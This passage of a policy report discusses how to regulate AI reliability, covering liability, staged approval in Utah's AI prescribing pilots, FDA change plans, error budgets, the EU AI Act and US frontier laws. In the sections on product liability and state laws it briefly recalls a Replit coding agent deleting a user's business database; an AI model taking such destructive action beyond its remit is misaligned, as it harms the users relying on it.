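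Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also argues that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood dangers. This matters a great deal for AI because most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Stoica's legal protection for companies that disclose incidents would help with part of this problem. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal for building on tort law and thought that detailed regulation might be premature. He now considers liability alone inadequate and wants independent parties to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs. He attributes the change to the arrival of highly dangerous capabilities, so his new position applies less directly to systems such as a refund agent.

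Even Thierer's institute has published doubts about the courts. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that leaving AI mainly to judges, though tempting, would be hard to contest only if courts were expert and efficient and lawsuits were well founded.

Howell's preferred remedy is insurance, which pays victims without anyone having to predict the particular harm. But insurers must still set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or how well the customers control them, and one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. A few specialist insurers offer cover. Munich Re insures the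 performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool. This resembles a reliability requirement in which the insurer is the judge and the operating conditions are limited to one narrow job.

### The comparison with human conduct

Stoica observes that everyone is capable of crime, yet the law punishes people for crimes they commit rather than locking everyone up as a precaution. He thinks the law should treat AI the same way, especially as its behaviour becomes more human-like.

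The comparison with imprisonment works best against rules that restrict a model for its capabilities alone, but it is weak even there. Keeping a product off the market loses its developer money and deprives customers of a useful tool, but it takes away nobody's liberty. A licence is a closer parallel to a reliability requirement. Drivers must pass a test before they drive alone, and doctors must qualify before they treat patients, even if they have never hurt anyone. Stoica grants this when he lists "baseline qualifications" among the ways society regulates driving and medicine. He also proposes that whatever is illegal for a human should be illegal for AI, and that regulation should go no further. Since unlicensed driving is illegal for humans even when nobody is harmed, his principle allows a licensing requirement for AI drivers.

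A short examination tells us more about a person than about an AI system. A driving examiner can judge someone from perhaps forty minutes of driving because a person who can manage one roundabout can usually manage another, whereas an AI agent may fail on a task almost identical to one it has just completed. Bad drivers also risk injury, prison and losing their licence, while any penalty for an AI agent's failure falls on a company. These differences are reasons to test AI systems more thoroughly than people. Thorough testing is also easier for AI systems, since testers can run the same system through thousands of trials and then release an exact copy.

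ICLE gives an example of how such a licence might change. American pilots need a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software that flies an aircraft. ICLE would replace such rules with performance standards. A self-driving vehicle, for instance, would have to show that it can keep its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. This would be a reliability requirement if it also specified a failure rate and a range of roads and weather.

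### Political misuse of approval

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also worries that, even if the tests were perfect, an official who can block a release could punish a company for its politics or extract favours from it. The danger is greater for AI than for most products because models produce speech. In May 2026 Cato described the White House plan as a possible "kill switch" over speech and innovation, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). The James Madison Institute points to China, where a light registration requirement for algorithms became a licensing system once regulators began to withhold approval from models that departed from "core socialist values".

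On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't enforce such a rule, so it shut the models down. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private negotiations. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written for Cato, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

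This is good evidence that governments may abuse power over AI companies, but weaker evidence against setting conditions before release. The government acted against Fable after the public had access to it, using a power not designed for approving AI models. Officials can withdraw products for bad reasons even in a country with no approval process. Courts can sometimes stop them. When the Defense Department tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a federal judge quickly blocked the move, which Wilf-Townsend (2026) describes as retaliatory in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*.

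Londoño dislikes the FDA's process, but thinks the White House's informal one may be worse. If Congress set up the process, officials would have to publish their reasons, tie decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass clear rules that apply only to significant risks and limit what regulators may do. A published failure rate for a defined job would leave officials less discretion than a general power to stop "dangerous" models. They could still favour a company by choosing tests that suit it or delaying the result.

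## The case for permission granted in stages

An authority can permit release in stages, although people on both sides often treat it as a single decision. The authority first permits a narrow use with close supervision, widens the permission as good results come in, and narrows or withdraws it if results get worse. Supporters of this approach accept Stoica's point that some failures appear only in use. They still put the burden of proof on the developer, but they ask for less proof while few people are exposed.

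Suppose an AI prescribing tool makes a harmful mistake in 2% of cases and nobody knows it yet. If 10,000 patients use the tool before anyone audits it, about 200 receive a harmful prescription. If 100 patients use it first while a doctor checks every prescription, the tool makes about two mistakes, and the doctor has a chance to stop both. A trial of this size has an 87% chance of producing at least one mistake, so the developer will probably discover the problem with little harm to patients.

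This calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That may not be true of a dangerous capability, because one of the first hundred users could want to make a pathogen. Limiting the number of early users doesn't protect against this unless the developer also vets them. And a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't withdraw them later. Staging is therefore better suited to reliability problems than to dangerous capabilities.

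### How lawsuits can supply evidence that approval lacked

The main legal argument for combining approval with later review comes from *A Products Liability Framework for AI* by Catherine Sharkey (2024), a law professor at New York University. Sharkey starts from US drug regulation. The FDA requires three phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug, yet much about the drug's risks remains uncertain when it goes on sale. The manufacturer learns more as patients take it, and may prefer to keep bad news to itself. Lawsuits counter this temptation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, under Sharkey's proposal either the manufacturer returns to the FDA with the new information or injured people bring it out in court. Regulators can then revise their rules in what Sharkey calls a feedback loop.

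Sharkey's example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the technique was new, nobody knew how badly it might contaminate groundwater, so regulators could hardly have written good rules. Like Lyons, Sharkey expects lawsuits to reveal which dangers are real. Companies try different precautions, and regulators later adopt the ones that work. Thomas Merrill, another law professor, adds that many of the feared harms never appeared, and that Europe gave up the benefits by regulating first.

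With fracking, companies drilled first and rules followed, whereas most advocates of staged release want to start with strict rules and relax them later. Merrill's comparison also relies on hindsight, since the same policy would look reckless if the contamination had been widespread. The medical example is closer to staged release, because a regulator sets conditions first and lawsuits then reveal what it missed.

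Approval can also prevent those lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a medical device's full premarket approval blocks most product liability claims under state law. Sharkey would let a claim proceed if it concerned a risk that the FDA had not weighed. Her rule partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating dangers, because a manufacturer would gain some protection by disclosing a danger before approval but remain exposed to suits over any danger it avoided looking for. But patients hurt by a disclosed risk might receive no compensation.

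### Why a modest requirement can work alongside liability

Economists have a separate reason for combining the two approaches. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) asked what happens when a firm can't predict how much care a court will expect of it. The firm may take too little care, because it has some chance of escaping liability even if it was careless, or too much, because extra care improves its chances in court. When the firm would take too little, a regulator can improve matters by setting a minimum level of care.

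The minimum can be lower than the regulator would need without lawsuits. The invented figures below show how this can happen for a firm that might cause a $1 million accident.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Chance of having to pay after an accident | Firm's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 25% | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 4% | 25% | $15,000 | $45,000 |
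| $10,000 | 2% | 20% | $14,000 | $30,000 |

Society does best if the firm spends $10,000, but the firm would rather spend nothing. If a regulator requires at least $5,000, the firm spends $10,000 because the threat of a lawsuit makes that its cheapest remaining option. Without that threat, it would spend exactly $5,000.

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so developers probably face this kind of uncertainty. The model therefore supports a fairly modest entry requirement as long as developers remain liable. It doesn't show that the requirement should change over time, because the firm in the model chooses a level of care only once. The case for stages depends on whether a regulator can learn enough from early use to decide better later.

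### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah offers a test of permission granted in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates an industry can together suspend or adjust a state rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that it had permission for an app, Nolla Derm, to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments to adults. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin.

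ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
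- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app referred to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The state's own account agrees with ABC's on the two physicians and the monthly samples.

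Utah uses more than one definition of error. A pilot of this type needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops to advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A hard stop is a rule that makes the app refuse a patient or pass the case to a human, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. Nolla adds that it must have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

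Five disagreements in 100 cases would therefore not stop the expansion, but one missed pregnancy would. The office says that missing a benchmark stops the advance. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription. Utah has thus specified the elements of a complete reliability requirement: the failures, the permitted rates, the operating conditions, who decides, and the consequences.

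The main weakness is the small number of cases. If the first 100 patients produce no serious error, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. After 500 cases without a serious error, the bound falls to about 0.6%. An app that makes a serious error with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100. The agreement test is even less demanding. If physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

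Physicians may also disagree with the app when it has made no mistake, because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and compare this with how often the reviewers disagree with each other. Nolla's first stage makes this comparison possible because two physicians judge each case independently. A 5% rate of disagreement with the app would be reassuring if the physicians disagreed with each other in 8% of cases, but worrying if they did so in 1%.

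The monthly sample would often miss uncommon errors. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 59% chance of including none of the five. The state then depends on patients to report side effects, which is reasonable for a mild acne cream but would be much less reasonable for a heart drug.

Utah asks for more evidence in a pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before anything goes to the pharmacy. Legion then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. The office says the evidence it demands should rise with the risk, and these stricter figures fit that principle.

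### What happened with Doctronic

Utah's oldest prescribing pilot shows how stages can change once they begin. Since January 2026, Doctronic has let patients request renewals of about 190 common medicines for $4. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

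The state let the pilot continue. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that a practitioner still had to authorise every request and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a bad-faith user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had postponed measuring most of them until later phases.

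The office later tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so a long run of simple renewals could have let it advance even for medicines with hardly any record. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own. The office also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

The results reported so far are hard to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its results for the state, and in 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety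 concern. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many renewals were reviewed, but those 13 cases are a good reason not to rely on the company's figure alone.

The AI and its reviewers may also agree when both are wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can see a patient's laboratory results, although some medicines on its list require blood tests for safe use. If the reviewing physicians lack the results too, they could approve the same unsafe renewal.

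### Planned updates to medical devices

Evidence from an early stage applies to the version used in that stage. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the earlier cases would be poor evidence of how the new one performs. The FDA has a procedure for this problem, the predetermined change control plan. It may eventually matter in Utah too. In ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, which a state can't waive.

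Ordinarily, a manufacturer may need a new FDA submission before it makes a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative that lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks that such a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

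Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke on brain scans, and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan would describe the data for retraining, a separate set of scans for testing, and the minimum results on both old and new scanners. The FDA reviews these terms before anyone knows how the new version will perform. After retraining the software, the company runs the agreed tests and can release the update without another submission only if the software passes. The company can't use the plan to turn the stroke detector into a tumour detector, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

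Setting the pass mark in advance makes it harder for a company to lower its standards after seeing a disappointing result. But the company runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't check each result before the update reaches hospitals. The procedure also works only if the company can foresee the changes. A company that builds a medical tool on another developer's general-purpose model can't describe updates that the developer hasn't planned yet. It would have to keep using a fixed version of the model, or delay each update until it had repeated the tests.

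### Error budgets

Software companies use a simpler mechanism, the error budget, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a failure. Google's engineers popularised it in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team sets a target for its service, such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows for the failures that new features tend to cause.

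A refund agent with this target that handles 100,000 requests every four weeks is allowed 100 failures. If an update causes 60 wrong payments, the team has 40 failures left. Under a sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that exceeds its error budget for the previous four weeks must stop all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. The policy also requires a written investigation of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

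Developers want to release new features, and operators want a stable service. The budget settles in advance how they decide whether the next release may go ahead, so both can check the same number instead of arguing after every bad week.

The method has some gaps when applied to AI agents. Stopping releases helps if an update caused the failures, but not if customers have started making requests that the agent was never good at. In that case the company should also reduce the agent's autonomy, for instance by having a clerk approve refunds again. A simple budget also counts a $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake equally. Utah's approach is better because it tolerates some disagreement with physicians but no missed hard stops. Finally, an agent's failures can go unnoticed. A web server automatically records a request it couldn't complete, but a wrong refund looks like any other payment until somebody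 checks it.

### Early users and permissions that never narrow

One objection to staged release is that the first users bear risks for the benefit of everyone who comes later. In Utah, though, the first patients have the most protection, because physicians check their prescriptions in advance. The risk is greater for patients just after the app starts prescribing alone, when a physician may not see a mistake for a week. Nolla's patients give informed consent, and the app treats a mild condition with well-understood medicines. The objection would be stronger for a hiring system, whose applicants usually have no such choice.

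Early users who are harmed should at least be able to get compensation. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves all legal remedies for people the system harms. But according to the JAMA Internal Medicine researchers, Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to arbitrate. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Arbitration would still weaken Sharkey's feedback loop, because it is usually private, so other patients and regulators may never learn what went wrong.

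Critics can also doubt that an authority will ever return a system to an earlier stage. By the time problems appear, customers depend on the service, the company has invested in it, and the officials who approved it may not want to admit a mistake. Utah's pilots are too recent to show how often this happens. Doctronic's terms did become stricter, but its pilot continued even after the board that licenses the state's doctors called for its suspension.

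Automatic rules are a better safeguard than trust in officials' willingness to act. Utah has such a rule for severe adverse events in pilots like Nolla's, though a skin cream will seldom cause such an event. For a smaller decline, Doctronic's contract lets the office ask for a plan to fix the problem and nullifies the contract if the plan is inadequate, which leaves plenty of room for negotiation. A rule could instead restore full human review automatically when the agreement rate falls below the entry threshold. Expiry dates also help, because permission ends if officials do nothing. A Utah pilot lasts at most 12 months unless the office grants one of two possible extensions.

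Small, safe stages produce evidence slowly. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, argues in Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025) that the risks of medical AI remain unknown until thousands of people have used it, so he wants stricter scrutiny before sale and liability afterwards. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that pace it would need nearly four years to reach 3,000, even if it made no mistakes and nobody changed the model. A regulator can recruit more patients under full supervision, supplement the pilot with tests on past cases, or keep a physician in charge of the decisions where a rare mistake would matter most.

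## What the law requires before and after release

Utah's pilots are based on agreements with individual companies. General AI laws cover whole markets, but as of December 2026 they require less proof of reliability than Utah does. No rule in this table sets a maximum failure rate.

| Rule | What it concerns | Who checks | Can it stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reliability, among other risks | Usually the developer | Yes | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
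| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | How reliably safeguards work | Authorities, after release | Yes | In force since 2 December |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly dangerous capability | The developer and the EU's AI Office | Not in advance, but the Commission can seek a recall | Enforceable since August |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury and damage from defects | Courts | No | Due in national law by 9 December |
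| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Dangerous capability | The developer, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No | California's in force, the others from January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Dangerous capability | The government, if the developer volunteers | No | Voluntary |
| US Senate draft | Dangerous capability | Undecided | Yes | No published text by mid-September |
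| US rules for federal agencies' own AI | Reliability and effects on people | The agency | Yes, within that agency | Issued in April 2025 |

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of how they are used in one of eight sensitive areas, which include hiring, education, border control and essential services such as credit. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products.

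According to the European Commission's text of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance by switching to a backup. Under Recital 74, an explanatory passage in the Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

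A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must declare in its instructions for use how accurate the software is and which metrics it used. If the company declares that the software picks the better of two applicants 82% of the time, the Act doesn't settle whether that is enough, so an authority that objected would have to argue that the figure was inappropriate for hiring. The company may also have chosen the metric on which its product does best. Article 15 thus leaves open the permitted failure rate, one of the six parts of a complete requirement, and gives little detail on the evidence.

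The declaration still lets buyers compare products and lets an inspector check whether a declared figure is true, which is much easier than deciding whether a system is good enough. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, without which two companies' figures may not be comparable.

Article 15 doesn't apply to many AI systems. A retailer's refund agent falls outside all eight areas, as does a general coding agent like Replit's. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception keeps the rule focused on the consequences of failure, but a very unreliable AI system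 can still lawfully avoid the accuracy requirement because its errors cost people only money.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Article 43 lets developers do this themselves in seven of the eight sensitive areas. The applicant-ranking company would review its own documents and quality system, declare that the product complies, and start selling it without needing an official to approve its test results.

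The remaining area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. These systems need a notified body to assess them, meaning an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, unless the developer has fully applied official European standards. A developer that has done so may choose to assess its own system. Those standards are mostly unfinished, and completing them could reduce the amount of outside checking.

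For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure that already applies to the product, and a notified body may examine the AI along with the rest of the product. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying official standards. The Omnibus keeps this option if those standards also cover all the AI requirements. The Omnibus also moves machinery to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent AI rules that apply by August 2028.

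The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for some assessments before release. These cover systems built on the developer's own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, and developers pay for them. But the provision applies only to systems that already needed an outside assessment, and it excludes regulated products built on the developer's own model. It will therefore mostly affect biometrics, and it does not give the AI Office a general power to approve chatbots or agents.

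A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are exempt if the developer specified them in the original assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plan for medical devices, but the FDA reviews that plan before the device goes on sale, while only the developer reviews the planned changes in the seven self-assessed areas.

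The AI Act therefore sets conditions before release but leaves most official verification until afterwards. Authorities do not have to examine every school's exam-marking software, and they can still order a non-compliant product off the market. But a developer's optimistic reading of "appropriate" may go unchallenged for a long time. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves ineffective and notified bodies have the capacity.

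### Missing standards and a later start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Systems in the eight sensitive areas must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. They concluded that imposing the duties before the standards and authorities were in place would cost companies too much.

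Harmonised standards affect who has to prove whether a product complies with the law. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. A developer that follows a weak standard may therefore need little evidence of its own.

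The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company runs its processes. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The October 2025 draft includes testing, control of changes, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It explains quality as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements". A company could therefore have excellent procedures for measuring and recording its software's performance even if the software ranks applicants badly.

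Work on the accuracy standard that Article 15 needs is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of the German project. The resulting document will contain terms, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A document this broad can explain how to measure and report accuracy, but it seems unlikely to set one acceptable failure rate for both exam marking and face recognition, so developers will probably still choose the rate themselves.

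Standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were also still in development in the summer, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. To speed up the work, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation of members went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. Companies will get guidance sooner, but it may contain faults that members pointed out during the consultation. The bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

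The later start also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the applicant-ranking company launches in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

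This exemption spares companies from reworking products that were lawful at launch. But it rewards those that release just before the deadline. It also gives the owner of a flawed system a reason to leave the design unchanged, because the full set of duties could apply after a thorough repair.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

One European rule does make release depend on how reliably safeguards work. The Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators that can readily and reproducibly make such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

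The legal test for a general image generator is whether its safeguards are reliable, even though the harm comes from a dangerous capability. According to the European Parliament and Council, the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harmful output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Developers must also account for foreseeable attempts to circumvent the safeguards, and they must correct reported misuse.

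Developers have no permitted failure rate to aim at. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 forbidden requests, the developer must judge whether one success in 1,000 is a sufficient reduction, and an authority may later disagree. A fixed rate per request would also have a weakness, because determined users can try again. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible test of the filter would therefore have to count successful attacks by persistent users as well as failures on single requests.

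### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a high-risk system is on sale, its developer must follow a written plan for monitoring it. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose one format for these plans, leaving a voluntary template due by September 2027. Developers can adapt their monitoring to their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare failure rates across products.

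Developers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, developers ordinarily have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The developer must also investigate the incident, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

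The deadlines are short, but they depend on somebody noticing the failure. If ranking software wrongly rejects older applicants, none of them may learn why they weren't interviewed, and the 15-day period may never begin. The reporting duty also covers only serious incidents, so a rise in ordinary errors from 1% to 5% need not be reported, even though it could be the best early warning of something worse.

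artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the law, dates this reporting duty to 2 August 2026. The rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, however. Until then the duty seems to have little or nothing to apply to.

National authorities will supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises most of those that come from the same company as their underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, impose fines and order a recall. A company that refuses to comply can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority asks the office to investigate a suspected breach, the office has up to four months to decide whether to act, so this route may be slow when a fault is already doing damage.

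### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the rules focuses on biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The systemic-risk rules therefore mainly concern dangerous capabilities.

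The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

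A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission has to identify a problem and ask for a remedy, much as the agency would under Anthropic's framework. It can also negotiate with the developer and make its promises binding. Negotiation may fix the problem sooner than a contested recall would, but the result will depend on how well the officials understand the model compared with its developer.

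### Compensation for defective software

EU countries must adopt the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

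The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case, which reduces the developer's advantage in information. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect was likely.

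Liability rules also link compensation to the requirements developers must meet before release. Suppose a medical device misreads scans and injures a patient. If its developer ignored a mandatory accuracy requirement that would have protected the patient, the court can start by presuming that the device was defective. Delaying the AI Act's requirements therefore also delays some of this help for victims.

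The directive leaves out many reliability failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Jason Lemkin could not have used it to recover the cost of his deleted business database. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a customer receiving too small a refund, and discrimination in hiring is not by itself grounds for a claim. People harmed in these ways would have to rely on contracts or other laws.

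Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they released the product or while it remained under their control. Countries may remove this defence for some products. Where it remains, the first victims of an unforeseeable failure may get nothing, as under negligence law, but the manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

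### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a response to an "evidence dilemma", the choice between regulating too early and too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own methods for managing severe risks, but requires them to publish these methods and gives the state ways to check their claims.

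Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. None of this requires the state's approval, and the published methods address catastrophic risks rather than everyday mistakes. A company that breaks the law can face a civil penalty, but its model can stay on the market.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine is small for a company with so much revenue, so publicity or the threat of stricter laws may do more to change its behaviour.

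These reports will contain little information about ordinary reliability. California's SB 53 limits "critical safety incidents" to events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Replit deletion would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and Replit is not a frontier developer.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An annual audit can reveal whether a company follows its published methods, but it will often come after a model's release, and a company can fully comply with methods that are too lax.

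Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to build up independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the law regulates, but their recommendations would subject those companies to more checking. The approach is a sensible way to learn about rare dangers, but learning how often AI systems fail at their normal work would require a different set of reports.

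### Proposals in Washington

No federal law requires a frontier developer to pass a test before release, and the June 2026 executive order leaves government testing voluntary. In a policy blueprint that month, OpenAI proposed making evaluation mandatory but not letting the result block a release. Under this proposal, officials would learn about dangerous models earlier, but they would need some other legal power to intervene if a developer released one anyway.

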